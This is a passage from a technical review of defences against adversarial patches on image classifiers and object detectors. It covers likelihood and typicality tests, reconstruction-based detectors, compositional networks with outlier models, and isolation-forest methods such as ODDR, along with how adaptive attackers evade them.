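A patch can also make an image more probable, although the example so far has assumed that it makes it less probable. The CIFAR-10 model from Nalisnick's group averaged 2.389 bits per dimension on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which means it assigned them a much higher probability than the animals and vehicles it was trained on. It assigned a higher probability still to a picture of a single colour, at 0.589. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing assigned a higher probability to handwritten digits, at 1.833, than to new pictures of clothing, at 2.958. PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, another common type of generative model, had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not help.

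The explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues propose is that the house numbers have about the same average colours as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. A model of one pixel shows why this matters. If the model is a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, and the data have the same mean but variance $v$, the average log-density of the data is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{v}{2\sigma^2}$$

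This gets larger as $v$ gets smaller, so data that stay close to the mean get a higher likelihood than the model's training data. Nalisnick's group used an approximation to derive a similar result for a simplified version of Glow. They also faded images towards grey, which reduces the variance, and the likelihood went up as predicted.

An attacker could exploit this by putting a low-contrast sticker over a detailed part of the scene, such as leaves behind the sign. The patched image might well get a higher likelihood than the original, and a defence that flags only improbable images would then miss it.

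### Three proposed repairs

One fix is to flag images that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but in practice nobody would see it, because vastly more sequences have about 100 tails. Statisticians call those sequences the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argue in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that image models behave the same way. An all-black image had the highest probability density of all the inputs tested on a model of clothing pictures, yet the model never produced one.

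Their test takes a batch of $M$ images, which may be just one, and raises an alarm if

$$\left| \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat{H} \right| > \epsilon$$

Here $\hat{H}$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the training images. The defender finds $\epsilon$ by repeatedly drawing batches of clean images from a held-out set and recording how much each batch's average differs from $\hat{H}$. The test detected several of the difficult cases from the 2018 paper, but its results on the same pair of datasets varied drastically between types of generative model.

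Another approach scores an image by the ratio of its likelihoods under two models. According to Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Ren and colleagues trained the second model on randomly altered copies of the training images, so that it learned mainly the background. Taking the ratio should largely cancel out the background's influence.

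Serrà and colleagues themselves blame image complexity. They took pictures of random noise and averaged them over larger and larger blocks, until each picture was a single colour, and the likelihood rose as the pictures became simpler. They then measured complexity by compressing images with standard programs such as PNG. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9, so the size of the compressed file would have been almost as good at finding outliers as the model. Their repair subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's own cost, with both in bits per dimension:

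$$S(x) = -\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D} - L(x)$$

A high score means that the model describes the image poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor.

They measured the improvement by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal image. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers and from 0.609 to 0.931 for traffic signs. It helped less with images similar to the training data. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the AUROC for CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs, rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applied a similar correction to diffusion models, which generate images by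 removing noise step by step.

None of these fixes was tested on patches. They were all tested on telling one entire dataset from another, which is easier than detecting a patch because every part of an outlier image is unfamiliar. There is little reason to expect better results on patches, since all three methods still give the whole image a single score. A shift of 0.04 bits per dimension is also too small for a typicality test to detect. The complexity correction might hide a patch with a busy texture, because the texture also makes the compressed file larger.

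### Reconstructing an image from its predicted class

A detector can use reconstruction error instead of likelihood. *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks* (Deng, Rahman and Wright, 2020) adapts a method that other researchers designed for small perturbations of the whole image. The classifier produces a separate list of 16 numbers for each class. A second network, the decoder, receives only the list for the class that the classifier has chosen and tries to redraw the image from it. If a patch makes the classifier read a handwritten 3 as a 0, the decoder draws from the list for 0, and the result should look quite different from the input. The system raises an alarm if the difference is larger than it is for 95% of clean test images.

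Deng's group tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. They used an ordinary convolutional network (CNN) and two capsule networks, in which groups of neurons represent parts of objects and their positions. The naive attacker tried only to fool the classifier. The adaptive attacker also tried to keep the reconstruction error low, and the group tested 14 weights for this second goal.

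Their "adversarial detection rate", labelled "flagged" in the table, is the share of all patched images that set off the alarm, including those where the patch failed to fool the classifier. Undetected errors are patched images that fooled the classifier without setting off the alarm, also given as a share of all patched images. The adaptive figures are for the weight that produced the most undetected errors.

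| Dataset and network | Flagged, naive → adaptive, % | Undetected errors, naive → adaptive, % |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN | 18.0 → 7.8 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| MNIST, capsule | 98.6 → 87.0 | 0.3 → 0.6 |
| MNIST, improved capsule | 98.8 → 81.3 | 0.1 → 0.6 |
| SVHN, CNN | 24.9 → 30.2 | 1.9 → 2.6 |
| SVHN, capsule | 83.5 → 17.5 | 2.3 → 10.6 |
| SVHN, improved capsule | 60.7 → 33.1 | 6.5 → 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 30.9 → 24.4 | 23.5 → 35.6 |
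| CIFAR-10, capsule | 55.4 → 18.8 | 27.1 → 47.2 |
| CIFAR-10, improved capsule | 40.4 → 25.3 | 24.8 → 29.4 |

The high detection rates on MNIST are weak evidence that the defence stops attacks. The capsule network flagged 98.6% of naively patched digits, but the patch had fooled the classifier on only 5.2% of them, so nearly all the alarms were for failed attacks. On CIFAR-10, where the patches did work, the adaptive attacker fooled the capsule network on 56.8% of images and went undetected on 47.2%. The defence therefore caught only 17% of the adaptive attacker's successful attacks, compared with 52% of the naive attacker's. The other two networks also missed about four in five of the successful adaptive attacks.

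The method keeps some of its value against an adaptive attacker, as Deng and colleagues conclude, but their test favored the method because each patch covered 40% of the picture. Smaller patches rarely fooled the classifiers in this test. A patch covering 2% of the picture would add much less to the reconstruction error of the whole image, and Karmon and colleagues had already shown that a patch of that size can fool a stronger classifier.

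Clean images from the more complex datasets, SVHN and CIFAR-10, also had larger and more spread out reconstruction errors than those from MNIST, perhaps because SVHN and CIFAR-10 images have backgrounds. With a wider spread, a patch has to cause a larger error to stand out. Deng's group left open whether the method could work on photographs as varied as those in ImageNet.

### Image residuals

A simple filter can take the place of the decoder. Arvinte, Tewfik and Vishwanath (2020), in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals*, remove noise from an image with wavelets, a standard way of separating fine detail from coarse structure. Subtracting the smoothed image from the original leaves the residual, which contains mostly fine detail:

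$$R(x) = x - g(x; \sigma)$$

Here $g$ is the filter and $\sigma$ sets how strongly it smooths. A busy patch shows up in the residual as a bright block. A small neural network takes the entire residual map as input, so averaging doesn't hide a strong signal in one place. Unlike a generative model, this network must be trained on examples of patched images.

The defence worked well against an attacker who did not know about it. Arvinte's group trained the network on faint patches, whose pixels could change by at most 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. It also caught 95% of patches with no such limit, with almost no false alarms, but catching 95% of the faintest patches meant false alarms on about 26% of clean images. All the tests used CIFAR-10, with patches that covered at most 6.25% of the image.

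The defence did much worse when the attacker could choose where to put the patch. In one experiment, the attacker knew nothing about the patch detector and tried many positions. At the standard setting, the defence blocked the patch at every position tried for only 8% of images. A stricter setting protected about half of the images but raised false alarms on 17% of clean ones.

An adaptive attacker optimised patches of 6 by 6 pixels to both fool the classifier and evade detection. This worked 32% of the time at a random position, and on 88% of images when the attacker could pick the best of 40 positions. The patches that succeeded had smoother textures and more gradual changes of colour, which Arvinte and colleagues call "almost *natural*". The defence looks for fine detail, so the optimised patches avoided it. A defence based on likelihood would probably have the same trouble, because generative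 models assign high likelihood to smooth regions.

### Photographed patches

The experiments above inserted patches digitally into small images. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, had earlier collected 1,011 phone photographs of 60 printed patches, taken by 20 volunteers in public places. The patches were designed to make object detectors report things that aren't there, such as a person or a suitcase, and usually took up about 2% of the picture. The group used the photographs to test several ways of flagging patches.

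The density and uncertainty tests examined the objects that the detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, reported. It reported 4,428 objects with at least 30% confidence, including 273 false objects caused by patches. For each reported object, the density test measured how close its internal features were to those of ordinary objects with the same label. The uncertainty test repeatedly switched off a random half of the features and recorded how much the predicted label changed. Both tests separated the false objects from the rest. Uncertainty was particularly effective, and adding density improved the results only marginally. Braunegg and colleagues suggest that many of the false objects lie close to the boundary between two labels. Neither test would catch a patch that hides an object, because the detector would report no object to examine.

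Other tests examined the image directly, without using the object detector. Braunegg's group resized each photograph to 600 by 600 pixels, cut it into windows of 32 by 32, and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it, on windows from ordinary photographs. A density model fitted to the compressed windows did poorly at identifying windows that contained a patch. Reconstruction error worked much better, but it also flagged foliage and other fine natural textures. A patch that covers 2% of the picture has the area of about seven windows, so some windows can lie entirely inside the patch, where the rest of the scene doesn't dilute their error.

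Braunegg's group also trained a Faster R-CNN model to find patches, using artificial examples pasted into photographs. It reached an AP@0.5 of 0.943 on the real photographs when it was also trained to find ordinary objects. When the pasted squares and circles contained random noise instead of adversarial patterns, the AP was still 0.936. The model had apparently learned to spot bright, busy shapes that look out of place, rather than anything specific to attacks. The group expected that an attacker with access to the patch detector could evade it, or could make patches whose colours and textures match natural scenes. They didn't test either, so the results apply only to an attacker who ignores the defence.

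### AutoDetect

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) applies an autoencoder to a different problem, poisoned training data. The attacker adds a patch to some of an object detector's training images and changes their labels, so that the trained model makes mistakes whenever the patch appears. The patch doesn't need to be optimised against any model, and those in the study included a chessboard pattern and a picture of a banana. Good results on such patches are weak evidence that the method would work on patches optimised to evade detection.

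AutoDetect computes the reconstruction error at every pixel of a 320-by-320 image and averages it over every 25-by-25-pixel square. The image's score is the highest of these averages, and the method flags the image if this score is high compared with the averages from clean images. The main test patch was also 25 by 25 pixels, or 0.6% of the image. AutoDetect reached an AUROC of 0.965 on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and 0.941 on a small set of pictures of military and civilian vehicles. Three methods from industrial inspection scored about 0.5 on COCO. They are designed to find defects in pictures of near-identical products, and everyday photographs are probably too varied for them.

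Liezenga's group also varied the patch and slice sizes on COCO, which directly measures dilution. The table shows some of the AUROC values.

| Slice width, pixels | 15-pixel patch | 25-pixel patch | 40-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.831 | 0.853 | 0.927 |
| 25 | 0.527 | 0.965 | 0.951 |
| 40 | 0.509 | 0.755 | 0.986 |

A 15-pixel patch fills 36% of a 25-pixel slice, but the AUROC is only 0.527, hardly better than guessing. In a 40-pixel slice, where the patch fills 14%, the AUROC is 0.509. This is partly because the patch has to stand out from the worst-scoring slice of an ordinary scene, which may show leaves or gravel. Still, if a patch can go undetected in a slice only a few times its size, an average over the whole image is unlikely to reveal it.

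Detection worked best when the slice was the same size as the patch, but a defender usually doesn't know the patch size in advance. Even with matching slices, the smallest patches were hard to detect, with an AUROC of only 0.632 for a 10-pixel patch. Liezenga and colleagues point out that such small patches may not be much use to an attacker.

The false alarm rate may be a bigger obstacle. On a third set of photographs, half of them patched, AutoDetect was right 95% of the time, so it may have raised false alarms on up to 10% of the clean images. That rate could be acceptable for cleaning a training set, where a false alarm means losing one usable picture, but it would be far too high for a camera that takes 30 frames a second.

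## Explaining each part of an image as object or outlier

A compositional convolutional network (CompNet) treats an adversarial patch as an occluder. At each location in an image, a generative model of each class competes with an outlier model of miscellaneous image content. Because the network scores each location separately, the rest of the image cannot dilute the effect of a small patch.

Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020) designed the network to handle everyday occlusion and described it in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*. Cosgrove's group then tested it on adversarial patches. The network labels an image in a single pass.

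### A dictionary of parts

A CompNet starts with the convolutional layers of an ordinary classifier, such as VGG-16. The layer used in the patch tests turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of locations. Each location has a feature vector, a list of 512 numbers that summarises the shapes and textures around that location. The network scales every vector to length 1, so only its direction matters.

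The designers then cluster the feature vectors from all the training images. Vectors in one cluster tend to come from pieces of pictures that look alike, such as the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus, even though nobody has labelled these parts. The clusters form a dictionary. Each entry $k$ has a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for directions:

$$p(f \mid k) = \frac{e^{\sigma \mu_k^\top f}}{Z(\sigma)}$$

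Here $f$ is the feature vector, $\mu_k$ is the direction at the centre of the cluster, and $\mu_k^\top f$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. The constant $\sigma$ sets how fast the density falls as the angle grows, and $Z(\sigma)$ makes the total probability 1. Kortylewski's group set $\sigma$ to 30, so a vector with a cosine of 0.8 gets about 1/400 the density of one with a cosine of 1, because $e^{30 \times 0.2} \approx 403$.

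*Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier version that recorded only whether each part was present or absent. It classified partly hidden objects well but was poor at locating whatever hid them. *Localizing Occluders with Compositional Convolutional Networks* (Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues, 2019) attributed this weakness to the yes-or-no coding, which discards information about how closely the features match a part. Replacing the coding with von Mises-Fisher distributions improved both classifying the objects and locating what hid them.

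### Where each part belongs

A stop sign should have slanted red edges near its corners and white letters across the middle. A CompNet stores such expectations as weights. The weight $\alpha_{i,k,y}$ is how strongly the model of class $y$ expects part $k$ at location $i$, and the weights at each location add up to 1. The probability of the features at one location is a weighted average over the dictionary:

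$$p(f_i \mid y) = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k,y}\, p(f_i \mid k)$$

The probability of the whole grid of features, $F$, is the product over all locations:

$$p(F \mid y) = \prod_i p(f_i \mid y)$$

One set of weights suits only one viewpoint, since a car's wheels appear in different places from the side than from the front. Kortylewski and colleagues therefore used four sets per class, and the CompNet uses the one that fits best. For cars, buses and bicycles, the sets came to represent different viewpoints without any viewpoint labels.

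CompNets also need the object to be well centred in the box. In a longer journal version of *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested CompNets at detecting vehicles. Average precision on unobstructed vehicles was 74.2% when a standard network proposed the boxes, and 91.7% when the CompNet itself located the object's centre and corners. The proposed boxes were often badly centred, particularly when they surrounded only the visible part of a partly hidden object. A patch that shifts the box might therefore weaken the defence even if the CompNet could have handled the patch itself.

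Training adjusts the dictionary and weights both to label images correctly and to give the features of the training images a high likelihood. The second goal was essential for recognizing heavily obstructed vehicles. When other objects hid 60–80% of a vehicle's area, a CompNet built on the ResNext network labelled 83.3% of vehicles correctly with this goal and 58.3% without it, close to the 55.9% of ResNext alone. On unobstructed vehicles, accuracy was above 99% either way, so testing only on those images would not have revealed the difference.

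### The outlier process

One poorly fitting location can greatly reduce a product of probabilities. If a sticker makes the features at one location 1,000 times less probable under "stop", the probability of the whole picture falls by a factor of 1,000, however well everything else fits.

A CompNet prevents this with an outlier process, which gives each location $i$ a hidden variable $z_i$. If $z_i = 0$, the object is visible there and the class model explains the features. If $z_i = 1$, something covers the object and the outlier model explains them instead. The outlier model uses the same dictionary, but its weights $\beta_k$ are the same at every location and for every class. The designers learn these weights from photographs that contain none of the objects to be recognised.

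Kortylewski and colleagues used five outlier models, some suited to plain surfaces and others to textures, and the network uses whichever fits best. Each model has to be specific enough to describe some kind of occluder well, but general enough to cover occluders that were not in the training photographs.

Let $q$ be the assumed probability that something covers a location. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the score of class $y$ becomes

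$$s_y = \sum_i \max\big\{\log[(1-q)\,p(f_i \mid y)],\ \log[q\,p(f_i \mid \beta)]\big\}$$

The contribution of location $i$ cannot fall below the second term, however badly its features fit the class, so there is a limit to how much one location can count against the true class. The second term is the same for every class. If a sticker looks like nothing in either of two classes, its location therefore adds the same amount to both scores and does not affect their difference.

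### The link to robust statistics

Statisticians use similar limits to keep faulty measurements from ruining an estimate. Suppose three thermometers in a room read 20, 21 and 22 degrees, and a broken one reads 100. The ordinary average, which minimises the sum of squared errors, is 40.75. If each reading can add at most 25 to the sum, the best estimate is 21, because the broken thermometer adds the same 25 for any estimate near the other readings.

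Black and Rangarajan (1996) showed in *On the Unification of Line Processes, Outlier Rejection, and Robust Statistics* that a capped cost and a hidden outlier variable can be two ways of writing the same problem. For an error $r_i$ and a cap $c^2$, the equivalence is

$$\min_{0 \le w_i \le 1} \left[ w_i r_i^2 + (1 - w_i)\, c^2 \right] = \min(r_i^2, c^2)$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 if the estimate uses the measurement and 0 if it discards the measurement for a fixed penalty of $c^2$. The best choice is always the one with the smaller penalty, which gives the capped loss on the right. Other robust loss functions lead to weights between 0 and 1. Black and Rangarajan were generalising line processes, variables that mark where a smooth surface in an image breaks off, for example at the edge of an object. *Graduated Non-Convexity for Robust Spatial Perception* (2019) uses their result in robot perception,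 and *Outlier-Robust Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) uses it to train machine learning models.

In a CompNet, the penalty at each location is its negative log-probability, and choosing the better of two models caps this penalty in the same way. The cap is lower where the outlier model fits the features well, rather than being a constant like $c^2$. An ordinary texture treated as an outlier therefore adds a smaller penalty than something that neither model fits well.

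A cap works better against scattered errors than against errors that agree. If four broken thermometers all read 100, the best capped estimate is 100, because its total capped error is only 75, all from the three working thermometers, while an estimate of 21 has a total of 102. An adversarial patch can produce errors that agree, because the attacker can design all of it to support the same wrong class.

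### What the cap does and does not prevent

A small example shows both effects. Suppose a picture has three locations and belongs to class A, and an attacker covers the third location to get the picture classified as B. The features at the three locations have probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001 under class A, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 under class B. The outlier model gives every location a probability of 0.05. These probabilities already include the factors $q$ and $1-q$.

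| Case | Class A | Class B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One location patched, no outlier model | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.00025 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003 | B |
| One location patched, with outlier model | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0125 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003 | A |
| Two locations patched, with outlier model | 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.009 | B |

In the second row, the outlier model replaces 0.001 with 0.05, and A wins on the evidence from the two clean locations. In the third row, the patch also covers the second location. The cap still limits how much evidence A loses there, but it does not stop the patch from supplying evidence for B. The patch looks like B at both locations, so B wins.

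With the outlier model, each clean location favours A by a factor of 5 and each patched location favours B by a factor of 6. If the same numbers held on a larger grid, the evidence would favour B overall once the patch affected about 47% of the locations. Without the outlier model, each patched location would favour B by a factor of 300, and the threshold would be about 22%.

A patch can affect many more locations than it covers. In the VGG-16 layer used in the patch tests, each feature vector depends on a region of about 100 by 100 pixels, and neighbouring locations are 16 pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch, which covers 2% of the image, can so alter the vectors at about a third of the 196 locations, although its effect is weak at many of them.

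If a defender raised the outlier probability to 0.2, A would narrowly win even with two patched locations, by 0.02 to 0.018. But the outlier model would then also replace B at the clean locations, where B's poor fit is useful evidence for A. On a clean picture, with 0.5 at every location under A and 0.1 under B, A's lead would shrink from a factor of 125 to about 16. The lead would be smaller to begin with for classes that are harder to tell apart.

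How much evidence for B can a patch supply at one location? The class models and the outlier model share a dictionary, so there is an upper limit. If B wins the location, its advantage over A is at most

$$\frac{(1-q)\,p(f_i \mid B)}{q\,p(f_i \mid \beta)} \le \frac{1-q}{q}\,\max_k \frac{\alpha_{i,k,B}}{\beta_k}$$

The attacker does best with a part that B strongly expects at that location but is rare in ordinary pictures. Suppose B gives the part a weight of 0.5, the outlier model gives it 0.005, and $q$ is 0.3, the value that Kortylewski and colleagues used in 2019. One location could then favour B by a factor of up to 233. Without the outlier process, A's own weight for the part, which can be almost zero, would replace $\beta_k$.

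The cap works well on occluders that nobody has optimised. When other objects hid 60–80% of a vehicle, the CompNet built on VGG-16 in the first 2020 paper classified it correctly 88.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for VGG-16 alone. The gain was much smaller when Kortylewski and colleagues tested 100 ImageNet classes. At the same level of occlusion, a CompNet built on ResNext was right 16.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for ResNext alone, which was trained on images with random squares blanked out. One likely reason is that with more classes, a wrong class is more likely to fit the visible parts almost as well as the true one.

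### Occlusion maps

The network computes the occlusion score at each location, the margin by which the outlier model fits better, under the predicted class $y$:

$$\text{occlusion score}_i = \log \frac{q\,p(f_i \mid \beta)}{(1-q)\,p(f_i \mid y)}$$

In the example with one patched location, the scores under A are $\log(0.05/0.5) = -2.3$ at the clean locations and $\log(0.05/0.001) = 3.9$ at the patched one, so a map of the scores shows exactly where the patch is.

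Kortylewski and colleagues tested such maps by covering parts of vehicles and comparing the scores with the true outlines of the occluders. White boxes and boxes of random noise were easier to locate than textured boxes, and other objects were hardest, probably because of their irregular shapes. The test included only images the network classified correctly, so it did not measure how good the maps are when an occluder causes an error.

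Cosgrove's group found that the maps also marked adversarial patches, including several at once and some that blended into the scene. In one picture the patches showed wheels, but the CompNet still marked them as outliers, probably because the wheels were in the wrong places. The class model fits a wheel only at certain locations, while the outlier model fits one anywhere. The group also measured how well the scores separated patch pixels from the rest on the vehicle images. With a low threshold, the scores identified most of the patch area but also marked more of the clean area.

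Much of that clean area is background. The class model has to describe the whole frame, including the surroundings, which vary more than the object does, so the outlier model often explains a particular tree or building better. Anything unusual on the object can have the same effect. In one failed defence, signs on a car's door and window made the car hard to recognise even before the attack.

*Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets* (2020) separates the object from its surroundings. The context-aware version uses the boxes drawn around objects in the training images to learn separate weights for the object and the background. Kortylewski and colleagues report that this reduced false alarms in the background. It also helped the network find objects, since the network relied less on cues such as blue sky around an airplane. In real photographs with 60–80%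 of the vehicle hidden, average precision (AP) rose from 40.4% to 59.6%.

Looking for connected regions of outliers might also help. A CompNet classifies each location independently, but a patch is usually one compact block, so an isolated outlier is more likely to be a false alarm. Black and Rangarajan had shown how an outlier process can include assumptions about how outliers are arranged.

The maps could also be used to flag patched images. Cosgrove and colleagues suggest that the network could output "uncertain" whenever something covers much of the object, so that a car could rely on other sensors or drive more cautiously. A branch in front of a stop sign would also trigger this output, which is reasonable if the branch makes the sign hard to read but would be a false alarm in a system meant to report attacks.

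A more serious problem is that the map depends on the predicted class. When the attacker in the example patches two locations, the predicted class becomes B. Under B, the three locations have probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, all above the outlier model's 0.05, so every occlusion score is negative. The map is blank, although the patch covers two thirds of the picture. A patch that succeeds by resembling the wrong class can therefore also escape detection.

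In other attacks, the label is wrong but the map still shows the patch. Cosgrove's group saw this on traffic signs, where the patch hid an important part of the sign and the network classified the sign as a similar one. An "uncertain" answer would have helped there, because the network had located the patch and only the information underneath it was missing.

It may be hard to get the best maps and the best labels from the same network. Kortylewski and colleagues found that CompNets built on VGG-16 located occluders better, while those built on the last layers of ResNext classified better. On vehicles mostly hidden behind other objects, the ResNext version's accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of a VGG-16 version that located the occluders about equally well. They suggest that ResNext features change little when part of the object is covered, which helps classification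 but makes the occluder harder to locate. A defender who mainly wants to flag patches might therefore choose a different network than a defender who wants the right label.

### Signs that differ only in a digit

CompNets have particular trouble with traffic signs. The CompNet that Cosgrove and colleagues tested was 98.2% accurate on photographs of vehicles without a patch, almost the same as VGG-16. On German traffic signs, it was only 61.7% accurate, compared with 95.2% for VGG-16.

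Many of the errors confused one speed limit sign with another. These signs differ only in their digits, and the dictionary contained generic parts shared by several of them. The class models for 30 and 80 therefore assign similar probabilities at nearly every location, and small differences in fit elsewhere on the sign can outweigh the difference at the digit.

This also makes the signs easier to attack. Suppose class A is a speed limit of 30 and class B is a speed limit of 80. Both give the first two locations a probability of 0.5, and the third location contains the only digit that differs. If a blank sticker covers that digit, the outlier model gives 0.05 under both classes and they tie at 0.0125, because discounting the sticker does not recover the digit underneath. If the sticker resembles an 8 and has a probability of 0.3 under B, B wins by 0.075 to 0.0125. The attacker needs to change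 only one location, because the others do not favour either class.

Part-based finetuning, which Cosgrove's group introduced, makes the features more sensitive to such details. It trains the network to predict the class from each location separately, using a simple linear classifier with weights $W$, and keeps the highest probability that any location gives to the class:

$$p(y \mid F) = \max_i\, \text{softmax}(W f_i)_y$$

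The softmax function turns the classifier's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A piece of red rim appears on many signs, so it cannot give any one of them a high probability, but a digit can. Taking the maximum over locations means that a digit at one location is enough to identify the sign. After finetuning, the dictionary had separate entries for "30" and "70", and clean accuracy rose to 75.9%.

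More distinctive parts may also help the attacker. A part that belongs to one sign has a large weight in that sign's model and probably a small one in the outlier model, so a patch that imitates it can supply more evidence at a single location. This could explain why patch attacks succeeded more often after finetuning.

To improve accuracy further, the group adopted a method from the 2019 version of CompNets. An ordinary network classifies the image first, and the CompNet decides only if that network's confidence is not above a threshold. Kortylewski and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.6 because they expected an occluded object to make the ordinary network uncertain. With a threshold of 0.95, Cosgrove's group raised accuracy on the traffic signs to 93.0%. When they used a threshold of 0.99 and a setting that made the ordinary network less confident, more images went to the CompNet and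 accuracy was 85.1%.

Unlike a branch, an adversarial patch can make an ordinary network very confident in the wrong answer, as the toaster sticker did. With a threshold of 0.95, the system would accept such an answer without using the CompNet. At this threshold, attacks on the traffic signs succeeded considerably more often than against the finetuned CompNet alone, but less often than against an adversarially trained network.

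## Finding regions whose statistics do not fit the image

A CompNet needs a model of every class it recognises. Other defences avoid this by comparing each region of an image with the rest of the image, or with ordinary photographs, and flagging regions with unusual colours or textures. Most of them process only the pixels, so an owner can put them in front of an existing classifier or object detector without retraining it.

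### Isolating odd fragments

*ODDR* (Chattopadhyay, Guesmi and colleagues, 2023), short for Outlier Detection and Dimension Reduction, describes a removal defence that searches a single image for fragments unlike the others. The defence slides a 20-by-20-pixel window over the image in steps of 10 pixels, which gives 441 overlapping fragments for a 224-by-224 image. Each fragment is a list of 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 colour values.

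An isolation forest, a set of random decision trees, then scores the fragments. To build a tree, the algorithm picks one of the 1,200 values at random and a random cut-off between that value's minimum and maximum across the fragments. It splits the fragments at the cut-off, then keeps splitting each group in the same way until every fragment is alone or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

An unusual fragment tends to end up alone after only a few cuts. Suppose six fragments are described only by their brightness: 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 50. The first cut falls somewhere between 10 and 50, and in 90% of cases it lands between 14 and 50 and isolates the bright fragment immediately. Isolating 50 takes 1.1 cuts on average, compared with 3.9 for 12, which has close neighbours on both sides.

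The forest averages the number of cuts $h(x)$ over all its trees and converts it into a score:

$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(n)}, \qquad c(n) = 2H_{n-1} - \frac{2(n-1)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of fragments, $H_{n-1} = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}$, and $c(n)$ is the expected number of cuts for a typical fragment. For six fragments, $c$ is 2.9, so the bright fragment scores 0.77 and the one at 12 scores 0.39. A score close to 1 indicates an outlier.

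Outliers that resemble each other are harder to isolate. If a seventh fragment has a brightness of 51, isolating the fragment with a brightness of 50 takes 2.1 cuts on average, and its score drops to 0.63. A large patch, or several copies of the same patch, can therefore look less unusual than a single small one. ODDR reduces this effect by building each tree from a random 30% of the fragments.

ODDR takes the 15–20% of fragments with the highest scores and looks for clusters of at least 20 to 30 of them. It does this for every image, so a clean image also has 66 to 88 "outliers", and ODDR leaves it alone only if they are scattered. Where it finds a cluster, it places a square over the highest-scoring fragment and simplifies the pixels inside by singular value decomposition. This method writes a grid of numbers $M$ as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

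$$M = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each pattern is a column of numbers $u_i$ multiplied by a row $v_i^\top$, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. ODDR keeps the strongest patterns, up to 70–85% of the total strength, and drops the rest. This removes most of the fine detail but keeps the broad colours. When the supposed patch is part of the object, this does less damage than a black square. It gave up to 15% better accuracy on ImageNet than filling the square with a single value.

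ODDR slightly reduced accuracy on clean images, from 81.2% to 79.8% for ResNet-152, a standard classifier, on 1,000 ImageNet images. Brown's patch at 38 by 38 pixels cut accuracy to 39.3%, and ODDR restored it to 79.1%. With a 50-pixel patch, ODDR raised accuracy from 4.9% to 80.3%. On Caltech-101, a smaller collection of object photographs, the 38-pixel patch reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 48.6%, and ODDR brought it back to 90.8%. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Chattopadhyay and colleagues report them for the best settings they found, including the size of the square. A defender who doesn't know the size of the patch can't tune the square to it.

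The tests on person detection are weaker evidence. A patch reduced YOLO's accuracy from 96.4% to 39.3% on the outdoor INRIA pictures and from 96.8% to 32.3% on the indoor CASIA pictures. These percentages match fractions with denominators of 28 and 31, so each test may have involved only about 30 cases. With ODDR, average precision was 83.2% on INRIA and 93.5% on CASIA, but it was 65% on INRIA for a naturalistic patch, one made to look like an ordinary picture.

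An isolation forest has no gradient, so the group's adaptive test targeted it indirectly, by requiring the attacker to keep the average and spread of the patch's pixel values close to those of randomly chosen clean fragments. This patch lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a smaller network, only from 78% to 73%, and ODDR raised it to 76%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that a patch becomes ineffective when it fits the image's statistics, but they tested only one way of matching those statistics. The forest compares 1,200 separate values rather than an average and a spread, and an attacker could search for a patch with a low forest score by trial and error, as Sparse-RS does, without a gradient.

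### PatchBlock, a version for small devices

*PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to the small computers in cars and cameras. It runs on the device's main processor while the graphics processor runs the vision model. It uses larger chunks of 50 by 50 pixels and replaces the random cuts with targeted ones. For a few randomly chosen values, it looks for the cut that leaves two groups far apart compared with the spread inside each. In the example with six fragments, a targeted cut would always fall between 14 and 50.

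PatchBlock also measures mutual information, which is how much the pixel values in one place reveal about those in another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y) \log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

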